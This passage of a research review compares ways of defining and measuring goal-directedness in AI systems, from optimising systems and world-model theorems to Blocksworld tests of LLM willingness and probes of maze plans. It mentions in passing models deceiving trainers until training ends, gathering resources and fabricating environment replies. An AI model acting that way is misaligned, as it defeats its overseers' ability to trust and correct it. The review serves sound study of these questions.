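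If the creation process counts, the courier with the table passes, but so does the courier with the recording, since whoever recorded the route would have driven another way if High Street had been closed. Kenton and colleagues think this wider reading is often the relevant one for detecting goal-directed behaviour, because simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them. That is true of thermostats, but the wider reading detects the design objective. For a goal to be the system's own, the system itself has to adapt while it runs. Otherwise the test can't distinguish a program that seeks Mill Lane from a program whose author sought it.

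A program whose code never changes can still pass this narrower test. The third courier's code is fixed, but it works out its route from information about where the roads lead. A language model with fixed weights may also try another method when an error message shows that a command no longer works. If developers retrain a model every week on its failures, the model and the retraining process form a larger system that can get round an obstacle within a week, even if the model alone never would. Anyone relying on the obstacle for safety should test the larger system as well.

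The labels also depend on which variables the experimenter includes, much as MEG scores do. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a blueprint that determines how a thermometer is built, which determines whether its readings are correct. With all three in the model, the blueprint is a decision and correct readings are the utility. The thermometer becomes the decision if the experimenter leaves out the blueprint, and the utility if the experimenter leaves out the readings instead. None of these descriptions is unreasonable, but a reader told only that "the thermometer is a decision" wouldn't know that a person decided how to build it.

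### Systems that settle on a target

In *The ground of optimization* (2020), Alex Flint defines an optimising system as one that tends to move from a broad range of starting configurations towards a much smaller set of target configurations, and continues to do so despite disturbances. This definition doesn't require separating the agent from its surroundings. One example is a program that calculates the square root of two by repeatedly improving a guess. If someone overwrites the guess while it is running, the program still arrives at the right answer. Another example is a building site, including the builders. If someone removes a wall at night, the builders put it back in the morning.

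The definition excludes a bottle cap, because water that escapes from the bottle has no tendency to go back in. It includes a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley, just as the criteria of persistence and plasticity include a marble in a bowl. Flint accepts this and treats optimisation as a matter of degree. A barrier would stop the ball, but a robot with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom could lift it over, so the system with the robot is more robust. A tree also qualifies, because it grows towards its full size even after losing branches, though it isn't divided into a part that optimises and a part that is optimised.

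The ball fails the causal test because it has no policy to change. Runaway global warming, which one reviewer of the essay objected would count as an optimising system under Flint's definition, fails for the same reason. A system can also pass the causal test without being an optimising system. The mouse's policy adapts to changes in the ice, but the mouse gets only one move and misses the cheese at least 30% of the time, so it doesn't reliably reach the target.

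In his essay, Flint also calls a system retargetable if a tiny physical change would give it a different target while leaving it just as robust. Flipping a sign in the robot's code might make it carry the ball to the highest point of the valley. No such change would send a ball there without the robot, and giving a tree a different leaf shape would mean editing the DNA in all its cells. The courier with the map can be redirected by changing one address, while redirecting the one with the complete table could mean rewriting a million rows, even though the two had driven identically until then. Retargetability therefore reflects how a system stores its goal and how easily an error or an attacker could replace it.

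### What adapting to new conditions requires

An agent that adapts to many changes needs some information about how the world works. In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem with the slogan that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. They proved something much weaker, because a regulator that does the same thing in every state can satisfy the theorem.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, come closer to proving the slogan. A causal model records which variables affect which others and how, so it predicts what will happen if someone intervenes. In their set-up, an agent makes one decision and has a fixed, known utility function. Someone changes the environment and tells the agent exactly what has changed, and the agent has to choose well without any practice. If it chooses optimally after every local intervention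 on the environment's variables, and after every random mixture of such interventions, its choices determine the causal model of everything that affects its utility. (This holds for almost all environments; the exceptions need finely tuned probabilities.)

A program's choices can reveal probabilities. Suppose a program guesses whether a parcel is fragile, and a right guess is worth the same either way. Normally 20% of parcels are fragile, so it guesses "not fragile". An experimenter announces that she will swap a proportion r of the parcels for fragile ones. The proportion of fragile parcels is now r + (1 − r) × 0.2, which reaches a half when r is 0.375. An optimal program changes its guess there, so someone who sees only the switching point can work out that the original figure was 20%. Richens and Everitt's proof uses many such switching points to recover the whole model.

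The result also covers imperfect agents. If the agent's expected utility is always within δ of the best possible, one can recover an approximate causal model. Its error grows in proportion to δ when δ is small, though it may miss weak causal links. Conversely, an accurate causal model is enough to find good policies after any of these changes. The paper gives the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had an unfamiliar treatment. To judge their risks well from the start, without experimenting on them, the doctor must know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms.

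No real agent copes with every possible intervention, and Richens and Everitt expect less robust agents to need only part of the model. Their proof also assumes that the decision doesn't affect utility by changing the environment. This holds for a program that guesses or diagnoses, but not for the mouse or the couriers, which achieve their goals by moving. According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the result in 2025 to sequences of decisions that affect utility through the environment.

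### What pursuing many goals requires

In a second theorem, the environment stays the same and the goal varies. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers an agent that receives a goal as an input, along with the history so far. A goal can be a sequence of subgoals, such as cleaning the kitchen and then returning to the charger, or a choice between several sequences. A goal's depth, n, is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. For every goal up to that depth, the agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can see which one it is in. Every state can be reached from every other, and the probabilities of moving between states never change.

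Under these conditions, the agent's policy determines a world model, which here means an estimate of P, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The error in each estimate is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If P is 0.75 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.20 for an agent that can handle goals of depth 11, and at most 0.06 for one that can handle depth 101. An agent therefore needs accurate knowledge for long tasks, even if it often fails.

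The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose an ideal mouse will make ten attempts to move right on the ice. Before it starts, it must commit to one of two goals: that at most r attempts succeed, or that more than r do. If each attempt has a 0.75 chance of success, the probability of more than seven successes is 0.53, so the mouse chooses "more than r" when r is 7. When r is 8, it chooses "at most r". From this switch alone, an observer can tell that the chance of success on each attempt is between about 0.74 and 0.84, and more attempts would narrow the range.

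Richens and colleagues tested a version of this on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely on some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about the models recovered from them. Those models were still accurate on average, and their error fell roughly as 1/√n as the agents learned to handle goals of greater depth n.

They also prove that an agent concerned only with the next step needs no such model. It can act perfectly by knowing which action is most likely to work, without knowing how likely. Coping with new environments takes strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals. For example, in a town where traffic jams and sirens always occur together, an agent could pursue any goal without knowing which causes the other. If someone banned sirens, the agent would need to know which causes which to predict whether the jams would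 stop.

These results concern what information a policy contains. Richens and colleagues note that the results don't show that the agent uses this information to plan. A table listing the correct turn for every address and every road closure would contain the road map in this sense, but an agent could follow it without searching for a route.

### Extensions and limits in 2026

The 2025 proof covers only agents that never randomise and can see everything relevant. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both restrictions. An agent that always succeeds more than half as often as the best possible agent must learn its environment, even if it chooses at random. Cifuentes also shows that the proof needs only a much smaller family of goals.

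*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) replaces the requirement of doing well on every goal with doing well on average, which is closer to how developers measure real systems. Its results are weaker for agents with a limited view. Two different hidden worlds can look the same to such an agent on every goal up to a given depth, so good performance can't always reveal which world the agent is in. Good performance does require a memory that separates histories when they call for clearly different predictions, but the agent need not make distinctions that its goals don't depend on. For example, a courier that has only delivered north of a river may have a perfect record without knowing what lies south of it.

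According to *World Models in Pieces* (2026), when the assumption of competence fails, an agent's policy alone can't identify the true model of its environment, because one can construct a false model under which the same policy would look competent. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) looks at agents' stored estimates of how well each action will turn out. Even when training is unfinished, these estimates may imply one specific world model, though it may not resemble the real world. Recovering this mistaken model may be more useful than recovering the true one for predicting what the agent will do.

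### The missing goal

None of these theorems shows what an agent wants. Richens and Everitt assume a known utility function, and in the later theorem the agent is given each goal. Both therefore leave open whether a trained system will pursue the goal its developers intended. The knowledge an agent must have under these theorems would serve other goals just as well, because a causal model of the environment is enough to find good policies for any utility function over the same variables.

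Richens and colleagues describe their result as the third of three related problems. Planning finds a policy from a goal and a model, inverse reinforcement learning finds a goal from a policy and a model, and their own method finds a model from a policy and a goal. Someone who has only the policy therefore lacks the model needed for inverse reinforcement learning and the goal needed for their method. Bellot and co-authors later examined this difficulty in detail.

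Suppose two mice on ice both choose to go right, toward some cheese, where slipping would send them left. One likes cheese and correctly believes that it will slip a quarter of the time. The other dislikes cheese and wrongly believes that it will slip three-quarters of the time, so it goes right in order to end up on the left. An observer can't tell from this choice which mouse likes cheese. But if the experimenter covers the ice with sand and both mice learn that they can no longer slip, the first will still go right and the second will go left.

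## Separating willingness from ability in language models

Behavioural measures such as MEG give a low score both to a mouse that tries its best but slips and to one that hardly tries. This is a particular problem with language models, which fail many tasks because they lack the ability to do them.

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea et al., 2025) proposes a measure that excludes failures of ability. It defines goal-directedness as a model's "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal". "Willingness" is a convenient name for this propensity, as long as it implies nothing about feelings. A model lacks willingness in this sense if it estimates a block's height accurately when that is its whole task, but carelessly when the estimate is one step in building a tower.

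### A score relative to ability

The score is

GD = (A − B) / (C − B)

where A is the model's average result, B is the average result of choosing actions at random, and C is the best average result that the model's abilities allow.

Suppose a model has four blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm tall, and has to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. A tower of two randomly picked blocks averages 15.0 cm, and a tower of the two tallest averages 17.0 cm. The model's measurements are a little off, so even at its best it would sometimes pick the wrong block and average 16.8 cm. It actually averages 16.2 cm. Its score is (16.2 − 15.0)/(16.8 − 15.0) = 0.67, so it achieves two-thirds of the improvement over chance that it is capable of.

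A model that is worse at measuring might manage only 16.2 cm at its best. If it averages 16.2 cm, it scores 1, even though its towers are no taller than the other model's. A negative score means the model did worse than chance, and a score above 1 means the researchers underestimated its abilities.

To find C, which is the hard part, Everitt and colleagues split a task into parts, test the model on each part separately, and simulate how it would do on the whole task if it performed each part as well as it did in the separate tests. For the two-block tower, the simulation starts with the true heights from a real run, say 9.0, 8.6, 8.4 and 6.0 cm. It then adds an error to each height, drawn from the errors the model made when its only task was to estimate a height. If the errors are −0.1, −0.3, +0.2 and 0, the estimates are 8.9, 8.3, 8.6 and 6.0. The simulated model therefore picks the first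 and third blocks and builds a tower of 17.4 cm instead of 17.6. C is the average over 10,000 such simulations.

### Building with blocks

The tests take place in Blocksworld, a text environment in which a model moves blocks by typing commands. The model can also measure a block's height, but the readings have a standard deviation of 10% of that height. The researchers tell the model that readings are noisy, that repeating them helps and that it can take as many as it likes. Each of the four main tasks uses three, four or five blocks.

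| Task | What the model has to do | Does it know the heights? | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Build the tallest tower from two blocks | No | Estimating a height |
| Cognitive effort | Name the most even split of all the blocks into two towers | Yes | Listing splits, working out tower heights, choosing the best split |
| Plan and execute | Find the most even split and build it | Yes | The same three, and building a specified pair of towers |
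| Combined | Find the most even split and build it | No | All five |

None of this is very demanding, since five blocks allow only 15 splits. To make building harder, the researchers gave each command in the plan-and-execute task a 20% chance of being replaced by a random one, and each reply from the environment a 20% chance of including an irrelevant Wikipedia passage. Their transcripts show the same disturbances in the combined task and the separate building test. This makes the comparison fairer, because the estimate of a model's building ability already includes their effect.

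Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each model attempted every task and every separate test 30 times for each number of blocks. The researchers left out reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they act, because these often made up the environment's replies.

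### What the models left undone

Most of the models did not make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest. They seemed to fall slightly short on information gathering and on the combined task, but the shortfalls were small enough that they could have been due to chance.

Much of the shortfall came from measuring too little. Every model took fewer readings per block when it needed the heights for a further task. In one run of the combined task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and wrote that it should probably take several readings. It then built suboptimal towers without taking any more.

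Taking fewer readings isn't always a mistake. In another run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured four blocks once each, then took three more readings of the two that seemed tallest and ignored the others. It averaged 2.5 readings per block and built the tallest possible tower. The score depends on the towers and not on the number of readings, so it doesn't penalize this approach.

The scores also differed from task performance. No model did the plan-and-execute task perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored very high because they built about as well in the full task as in the separate building test. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o scored lower because they built almost flawlessly in the separate test but did no better than the others in the full task.

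In one transcript from that task, a model recovers from a disturbance but then departs from its plan. The model had worked out that block a should stand alone, with b and c in the other tower. When it tried to pick up a, the environment gave it b instead. It correctly put b down and picked up a, but then stacked a on c. Its shorter tower was 5.1 cm tall, when 8.9 cm was possible.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which Everitt and colleagues take as a sign that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model. This evidence is limited because the tasks overlap. Three of them involve splitting the blocks into two towers and two involve measuring, so a model that skimps on one of these steps will lose points on more than one task.

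### Rebuilding a fallen tower

Two further tests didn't depend on estimating abilities. In one, the model had to stack 15 blocks into a single tower, which fell at a height the researchers had chosen in advance. They then told the model that strong winds were making the work very difficult and that it could either stop or start again. A version of GPT-4 stopped after its tower fell at five blocks. After its tower fell at 11 blocks, Gemini 1.5 Pro started again and stacked all 15.

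The models' persistence matched their ranking on the main tasks except for the Gemini models, a large exception because they make up three of the eight. Giving up also may not show a lack of willingness, since a model that has just been told about strong winds may reasonably conclude that the next tower will fall too.

*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) distinguishes premature stopping, in which a coding agent quits before it has looked into a fault or tried to recover from it, from carrying on after the evidence shows that the agent needs outside help. An agent that uses its whole budget trying to change a file it has no permission to edit is very persistent, but it would serve its user better by reporting the problem. A persistence test is therefore most informative when the agent has good reason to think that another attempt could work.

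The other test counted how many readings a model took when its only task was to estimate a height. Each extra reading improves the estimate by less, so the count shows how long a model keeps going as the returns shrink. The median count also matched the main ranking, except for Gemini 1.5 Flash. But the weaker models sometimes got stuck repeating the same command, which can produce a long series of readings that looks like diligence. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the count doesn't distinguish habit from deliberate effort.

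### Encouragement and discouragement

If low scores reflect unwillingness, encouragement might raise them. The researchers gave Gemini 2.0 Flash the information-gathering task with an extra line in its instructions, either "Really go for it" or a statement that nothing really matters, so why bother. Encouragement raised performance and discouragement lowered it, especially with five blocks. Even when encouraged, the model still performed well below what its abilities allowed.

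*Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar imbalance in five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Telling a model that its task was meaningless or too difficult reliably reduced both its effort and the quality of its work, as judged by another language model. Offers of money and appeals to a higher purpose had mixed effects. In four of the five models, the threat of losing money worked better than the promise of gaining it.

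They also asked the models to rate their motivation for each task from 0 to 100. The ratings correlated with the quality of the work at between 0.33 and 0.41. This correlation doesn't separate willingness from ability, because some of the low-rated tasks were ones that no model could finish, such as counting to a billion. The experiment with added prompts is more informative because the task stays the same. But a model that does less after reading that there is no point in trying hard may simply be following what looks like an instruction.

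### Other explanations for a low score

Everitt and colleagues checked whether the models did worse on the full tasks only because the conversations were longer. They led the Gemini models through the steps in one conversation, asking for each block's height in turn before asking for the towers. The models generally did better this way than on the full tasks, even though the conversation was at least as long. Gemini 1.5 Flash was an exception on the combined task with four or five blocks.

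The transcripts suggest that the models nearly always saw how the parts fitted together, so a failure to see this probably doesn't explain their results. They knew they had to measure first and then compare arrangements, although in three of the four tasks all the models needed a hint that their first idea might not be the best.

A model that understands each step may still be unable to manage them together. When the researchers ask for one height at a time, they decide when each step begins and how much attention it gets. A model working alone has to judge for itself how accurate each estimate needs to be. The separate tests don't measure this ability, so a model that lacks it will look unwilling.

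Later studies suggest that this kind of ability matters. Cao and Liu (2026), in *PSE*, divided the work of tool-using agents into planning, choosing a tool and using it, and gave one part at a time to a weaker model. Success fell most when the weaker model did the planning. In *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (2026), agents reliably completed several stages of an analysis on their own but did much worse when they had to run the whole analysis. With minimal instructions, none produced an acceptable final statistical comparison. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agents' failures, reports the same pattern across several benchmarks.

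Some of this happens because errors compound across steps. An agent that gets each of five independent steps right 90% of the time gets all five right only 59% of the time. The Blocksworld simulation accounts for this by carrying the errors from each step into the next, but it doesn't account for errors in coordinating the steps.

Gemini 1.5 Pro's remark that it should take more readings seems to favour willingness as the explanation, since the model had evidently identified the problem. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) describes a similar gap in search agents, which often judged their results to be useless and kept searching. The researchers told the agents things they might not have known, such as that they could answer without evidence or that the number of steps was limited. This changed when the agents stopped, but they still rarely stopped because of their own judgments. Most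 of the agents ran on small models, so the result may not hold for the best ones. The choice between calling this a lack of willingness and a lack of self-control is partly one of terminology, but in practice, giving such a model more information may not be enough.

The method can also overestimate willingness because it assumes that a model does its best on the short tests. Those tests set no limit on readings, yet the models in three sample transcripts stopped after three or five. Five readings leave a typical error of about 0.36 cm on an 8 cm block, and 100 would reduce it to 0.08 cm. A score of 1 therefore means only that the model worked as carefully in the larger task as in the short test, where it may not have done its best.

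Finally, a score below 1 isn't necessarily a fault. The score only covers the goal in the prompt, and developers may also have trained the model to keep its answers short and finish promptly. Such a model could be pursuing those goals very well when it measures each block once. Everitt and colleagues compare this to an animal that saves energy. They also point out that ethical behaviour often depends on pursuing a goal only partly, as when someone wants to make money but won't commit fraud.

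### Newer models

The eight models are now old, and nobody appears to have published a rerun of these tests on models from 2026. Acting on too little information may still be a problem. *DoGBench* (2026) cites a study in which search agents trained by reinforcement learning answered before they had enough evidence in 76.5% of runs.

Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) provide the closest recent equivalent in *Bridging Foundational and Agentic Capabilities of LLMs*. They collected benchmark scores for 15 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on seven abilities, such as reasoning and using knowledge. They also scored skills such as planning, choosing actions and recovering from errors as each model handled simulated requests from bank customers. They then used each model's benchmark scores to predict its scores on the bank tasks, based on how the two were related in models from other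 families. They call the difference between the actual and predicted scores the capability realization gap.

Claude Fable 5 scored 70.7, above the 62.7 its benchmarks predicted, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 54.8, below its predicted 68.5. The ranking of the gaps between actual and predicted scores stayed much the same when the researchers split the tasks into separate groups. They also had three models continue from the same points in the same conversations. Gemini 3.1 Pro consistently broke the bank's rules most often and Claude Fable 5 least often, with or without a reminder to check the requirements.

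This supports the idea that models with similar abilities can differ consistently in how well they apply them. It is weaker evidence about willingness than the Blocksworld scores, because the benchmarks don't test everything that the bank tasks require. The predictions were also off by 4.5 points on average, so only the largest gaps mean much. Because the method compares models with one another, the gaps average out to roughly zero, and they could look the same even if every model used only half its ability.

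### Classifying a model by its training

Other researchers look for evidence inside the model. In an early attempt, *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) define a policy's goal-directedness as how many times more likely it is to come from picking a random reward function and finding a near-optimal policy for it than from picking a policy at random. This ratio is hard to calculate, so they generate many policies in both ways and train a classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier gives a probability p that a policy came from a reward function, the policy's goal-directedness is p/(1 − p), so a probability of 0.8 gives a score of 4.

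In toy environments with ten states, the most useful clue was whether the policy chose actions that left it in the same state. Policies that came from reward functions did this less often.

Xu and Rivera then adapted the idea to language models. They reasoned that infrequent rewards favour policies that look further ahead, so they trained copies of LLaMA-2-7B on mathematics problems, taking the training signal from one random token (a word or part of a word) in each text, from ten, or from all of them. A classifier given the models' internal activity could tell the copies apart, even on problems from a different collection. This shows that the density of the training signal leaves a recognisable trace, but not that the copies differ in how they pursue goals, since learning to predict one random token requires no more foresight than learning to predict them all.

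### Mazes, rotations and keys

Arghal and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B on 300 grids, with ten runs on each. The model made the best possible move 100% of the time on grids without walls, but only 66.6% of the time in full mazes. Its rate also fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest. This decline suggests limited ability, since the goal in the prompt stayed the same. But the researchers had set the model to low reasoning effort, because at a higher setting it didn't finish its reasoning on large, dense grids. A model's effort can therefore depend partly on the settings a user chooses.

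The researchers next changed each grid without making it harder. They reflected it, rotated it by 90 degrees, swapped its rows and columns, or exchanged the start and the goal. None of these changes significantly affected the model's performance. A model that relied on a habit, such as usually heading right, would have done worse on some of the altered grids.

When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in all 100 runs, and nearly every move was the best available. When there was a key but no door, the model still reached the goal 98.9% of the time, but it sometimes picked up the useless key, and three-quarters of its wrong moves took it towards the key.

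Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. Their prompt may also have contributed, because it explained how keys and doors work even when there was no door, and stressed that the model had to pick up the key before it could open one. The model could solve this easy grid, so poor navigation is unlikely to explain why it went off course toward the key.

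A model's surroundings can prompt it to act even when it has no usable goal. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) replaced the task description with a meaningless placeholder and let models ask what the task was. GPT-5.6 Sol took an ordinary action instead of asking in 94.6% of its responses in a simulated online shop, 81.3% in a simulated household and 36.7% in a simulated science laboratory. It could still see its earlier actions, so it may sometimes have guessed the task correctly. But the result shows that random action is a low baseline for a test of goal-directedness, because a model that does what is usual in its environment will often beat chance, whatever goal the user gave it.

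Arghal and colleagues had also planned to use mazes that the model could see only in part, but dropped them because GPT-OSS-20B kept retracing its steps, walking into walls and heading for dead ends it had already seen. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model, made the same mistakes except for walking into walls. Its written reasoning was mostly about the current position and left out earlier moves. The researchers couldn't tell whether such failures came from poor navigation or from weak pursuit of the goal.

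### Reading the model's map

In the fully visible grids, the map that the researchers decoded from the model's activity helps separate willingness from ability, because more than half of the moves that were wrong on the actual grid were right on that map.

The map was most accurate on 11-by-11 grids, where a small neural network identified 75.7% of squares correctly from the model's activity, compared with 39.1% for a simpler linear probe. Even on the largest grids, the decoded positions of the model and the goal were on average less than two squares from their true positions.

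The match between the model's moves and the decoded map may mean less than it seems to. Over all moves, the model's choices were right on the real grid about 87% of the time and on the decoded map 82.5% of the time, so the real grid accounts for the model's behaviour slightly better than its supposed beliefs do. Arghal and colleagues attribute this to restricting the probe to one square for the goal and one for the model. When they allowed several candidate squares for each, the decoded maps accounted for more moves than the real grid did. But allowing several possible goals also makes more moves count as right, so some improvement was inevitable.

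The probe also identified fewer squares after the model's written reasoning (about 60%) than before it (about 75%). The researchers suggest that by the end of the reasoning, the model's activity has more to do with the next move than with the layout of the grid.

### What a decoded plan shows

Arghal and colleagues looked for plans by training another probe to predict up to ten of the model's upcoming moves. The probe predicted them all at once, so it couldn't use earlier moves to predict later ones.

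| Moves predicted correctly, in order | Before reasoning | After reasoning | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The next move | 41.5% | 66.5% | 25% |
| The next five moves | 7.3% | lower | 0.1% |

The next move was easier to decode from the model's activations after reasoning, while sequences of five or more moves were easier to decode before it. The activations therefore contain some information about moves several steps ahead, though the probe rarely predicted five moves correctly. Random guessing is also a weak baseline, because moves in a grid aren't independent. A probe that detected only the rough direction of the goal could predict "right" five times and be correct far more often than the one time in a thousand expected from random guessing. Comparing the results with this simple guess would show how much of the decoded sequence can be called a plan.

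The written reasoning also doesn't reliably show when the model chooses its move. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), researchers interrupted agents at many points in their reasoning and made them choose an action immediately. The preferred action typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. When the text stated a decision, the preference had almost always settled already, typically more than 500 tokens earlier.

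Even a clearly decoded plan might play no part in choosing the moves, because the probe could be picking up a by-product that doesn't affect them. The edits that Arghal's group made to the model's activity don't rule this out. The group copied in activity from a run with a different start or goal. Copying one layer at a time never changed the move in 456 attempts. Copying every layer at the positions where the model reads the grid did change the move, but this is close to showing the model a different grid. The result confirms that the model responds to where the goal is, but not that it follows the plan the probe decoded.

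A stronger test would change only the decoded plan in the model's activity. If the model then followed the altered route, as the Sokoban agent did, that would show the plan is part of how it chooses its moves.

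## How the criteria compare

Proof that a language model follows an internal plan would be strong evidence of goal-directedness under Ngo's six traits, but it would not affect the model's MEG score, which depends only on what the model does. Anyone who wants to know whether a system has a goal therefore needs a standard for choosing a criterion before applying one.

### Five tests for a definition

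In 2021 Adam Shimi, Michele Campolo and Joe Collman, who were working on AI safety, proposed such a standard. They read what philosophers, psychologists and AI researchers had written about goals, collected the ideas that kept coming up, and turned them into five tests for a definition:

1. It should restrict what counts as a goal, since otherwise every system has one.
2. The more goal-directed a system is, the better its goal should predict its behaviour, compared with a description of its mechanism.
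3. The more goal-directed a system is, the better it should adapt to changes in its environment.
4. The more goal-directed a system is, the longer the timescale of its goals should be.
5. A system should need only a minimal ability to reach its goal, but the more goal-directed it is, the more efficiently it should pursue that goal.

Shimi and colleagues didn't necessarily agree with all of this. They were recording what other people seemed to mean.

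The test about restricting goals responds to Shah's method for fitting a utility function to anything. The prediction test comes mainly from Dennett, though the physicist Max Tegmark has a version in which behaviour is goal-oriented if its effects explain it more easily than its cause does. By this definition, a football player's movements are goal-oriented because the wish to score explains them more easily, but the ball's flight is not, because the kick explains it. Adaptation was the least controversial idea. The reviewers found nobody who denied that a reasonably competent goal-directed system would adapt to new conditions.

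Unlike the other criteria, timescale comes almost entirely from AI safety. Psychologists will call a rat goal-directed even if all it wants is a pellet in the next few seconds. Safety researchers care about longer timescales because the behaviour they fear, such as gathering resources or deceiving a trainer until training is over, takes time to advance a goal. Timescale is therefore a better test of whether a goal is dangerous than of whether a system has a goal.

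The test about ability distinguishes how far a system could get towards its goal from how far it actually gets. A weak chess player may want to win as much as a strong one. DeepMind's AlphaGo lost to its successor AlphaZero, but that doesn't mean AlphaGo wasn't trying to win. Shimi had earlier suggested comparing a system with all the policies that training for a goal could produce with different amounts of computing power, not just with the best policy.

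Goal-directedness is less clearly linked to efficiency. Jessica Taylor designed a "quantilizer", which picks at random from, say, the best 5% of its options, in the hope that it will achieve its goal without the side effects of an extreme solution. Similarly, a courier that picked at random from the ten shortest routes to Mill Lane would waste some petrol but would still have the goal of getting there.

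### How the earlier definitions fared

Shimi and colleagues thought the intentional stance did well on prediction, which is its purpose, and on adaptation. It also fits the efficiency test, since an efficient system is closer to the rational agent that Dennett's predictions assume. But it relies on the everyday idea of a desire, never specifies what can be a goal, and doesn't treat long timescales as special. The reviewers' main complaint was that it is vague about what makes one prediction "better".

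Fernandez's utility-based version of the stance makes goals precise and excludes Shah's contrived functions because they are too complicated. How to measure simplicity remained an open question, and *Agents and Devices* gives one answer.

Ngo's traits passed most of the tests. Scale covers timescale explicitly, flexibility covers adaptation, and none of the traits requires a system to be good at reaching its goal. The reviewers found his account of goals hard to assess, because he defines goals in terms of the system's own concepts and nobody could yet say what a concept in a neural network is. They also thought his list describes where goal-directedness comes from better than it describes what a goal-directed system will do.

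Kosoy's definition makes goals precise and has a proven link with efficiency, but it is less useful for prediction. A policy with an infinite score is optimal, so an observer knows it will do as well as possible. A finite score only sets a minimum length for equally good policies. The policy itself can be arbitrarily complicated, and knowing its goal may not help much in predicting its next move. The definition also does not cover long timescales.

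The reviewers considered the utility-based stance and Kosoy's definition the most promising. Neither requires far-sightedness, so the reviewers evidently didn't treat it as decisive.

### The same tests on newer measures

MEG, the causal test and the score relative to ability all appeared after the review, so the following verdicts are not the reviewers' own.

MEG does best on ability, since it sets no minimum standard and gives a more reliable mouse a higher score. It restricts goals only if the evaluator excludes the system's own actions from them. It partly meets the prediction criterion, because it compares how well a goal predicts behaviour with chance, but not with how well a mechanism predicts it. It doesn't measure adaptation unless the evaluator deliberately changes the environment. A mouse with only one move to make can get the maximum score for that move, however short-sighted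 it is.

The causal test depends entirely on adaptation. It limits goals to the variables in the experimenter's model, and it can identify which of these a system values without assuming a utility function in advance. Its predictions are weaker, because knowing that a mouse values cheese isn't enough to predict how often it will get it. As MacDermott and colleagues point out, the test also separates agents from non-agents without measuring degrees of goal-directedness, whereas four of the five tests treat it as a matter of degree. In its proven form, the test requires too much ability of a system, since the proof assumes that agents choose the best policy after every change.

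The score that Everitt and colleagues use for language models is close to a formula for the ability test, but it helps little with the other tests. The prompt specifies the goal, so nobody has to find it, and a score of 0.67 means that the model is falling short of its abilities without indicating what it will do next.

### Six systems side by side

The definitions are easier to compare on particular systems. This section uses the three couriers and adds a fourth, an incompetent planner. It searches for the shortest route exactly as the courier with the map does, but its map is badly out of date. At each junction it chooses between two exits and takes the right one 60% of the time, which is the best anyone could do with that map.

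Some of the verdicts in the table come from the researchers who proposed the criteria. The rest are new applications of their definitions.

| System | Does a goal predict it better than its mechanism? | Ngo's traits | Kosoy's definition | MEG | Causal test | Score relative to ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | borderline | almost none | about zero | high | no, unless its designers count | not applicable |
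| Courier with a recording | no, once a road closes | none | about zero | maximum on ordinary days | no, unless its author counts | not applicable |
| Courier with a table | yes, until an unlisted closure | some flexibility, slight coherence | low | maximum until an unlisted closure | only in part | not applicable |
| Courier with a map | yes | all six to some degree | low | maximum | yes | 1 |
| Incompetent planner | yes, if the observer has its map | same as the courier with a map | low | near zero | yes | 1 |
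| Language-model agent | usually | all six to some degree | unknown | depends on the outcome chosen | often | usually below 1 |

The criteria give such different results for the thermostat because each compares it with something different. MEG compares it with a coin toss, and a thermostat that switches on the heater when the room is cold does far better. Kosoy's definition compares it with the shortest rule that would do as well, and that rule is about as short as the goal. The causal test compares its behavior with what it would do if the heater cooled the room, and it would still switch on the heater when the room was cold.

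*Agents and Devices* could classify a thermostat as either an agent or a device, for the same reason that Kosoy's definition assigns it no goal-directedness. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* describes a continuum from simple dynamical systems through living organisms to language models. It proposes using interventions to distinguish systems that store and stabilise information about a goal from those that only appear to have one. A thermostat might qualify as goal-directed more easily under that approach than under the causal test, since its dial stores its target temperature.

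A courier with a complete table would match the courier with the map on MEG and on Kosoy's definition, but not on Ngo's traits. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* illustrates this kind of difference with a simple type of computing machine. Some of these machines have several possible next steps and others have only one, but a machine with only one can imitate a machine with several. The imitating machine then belongs to one class by its behaviour and to the other by its mechanism, without contradiction.

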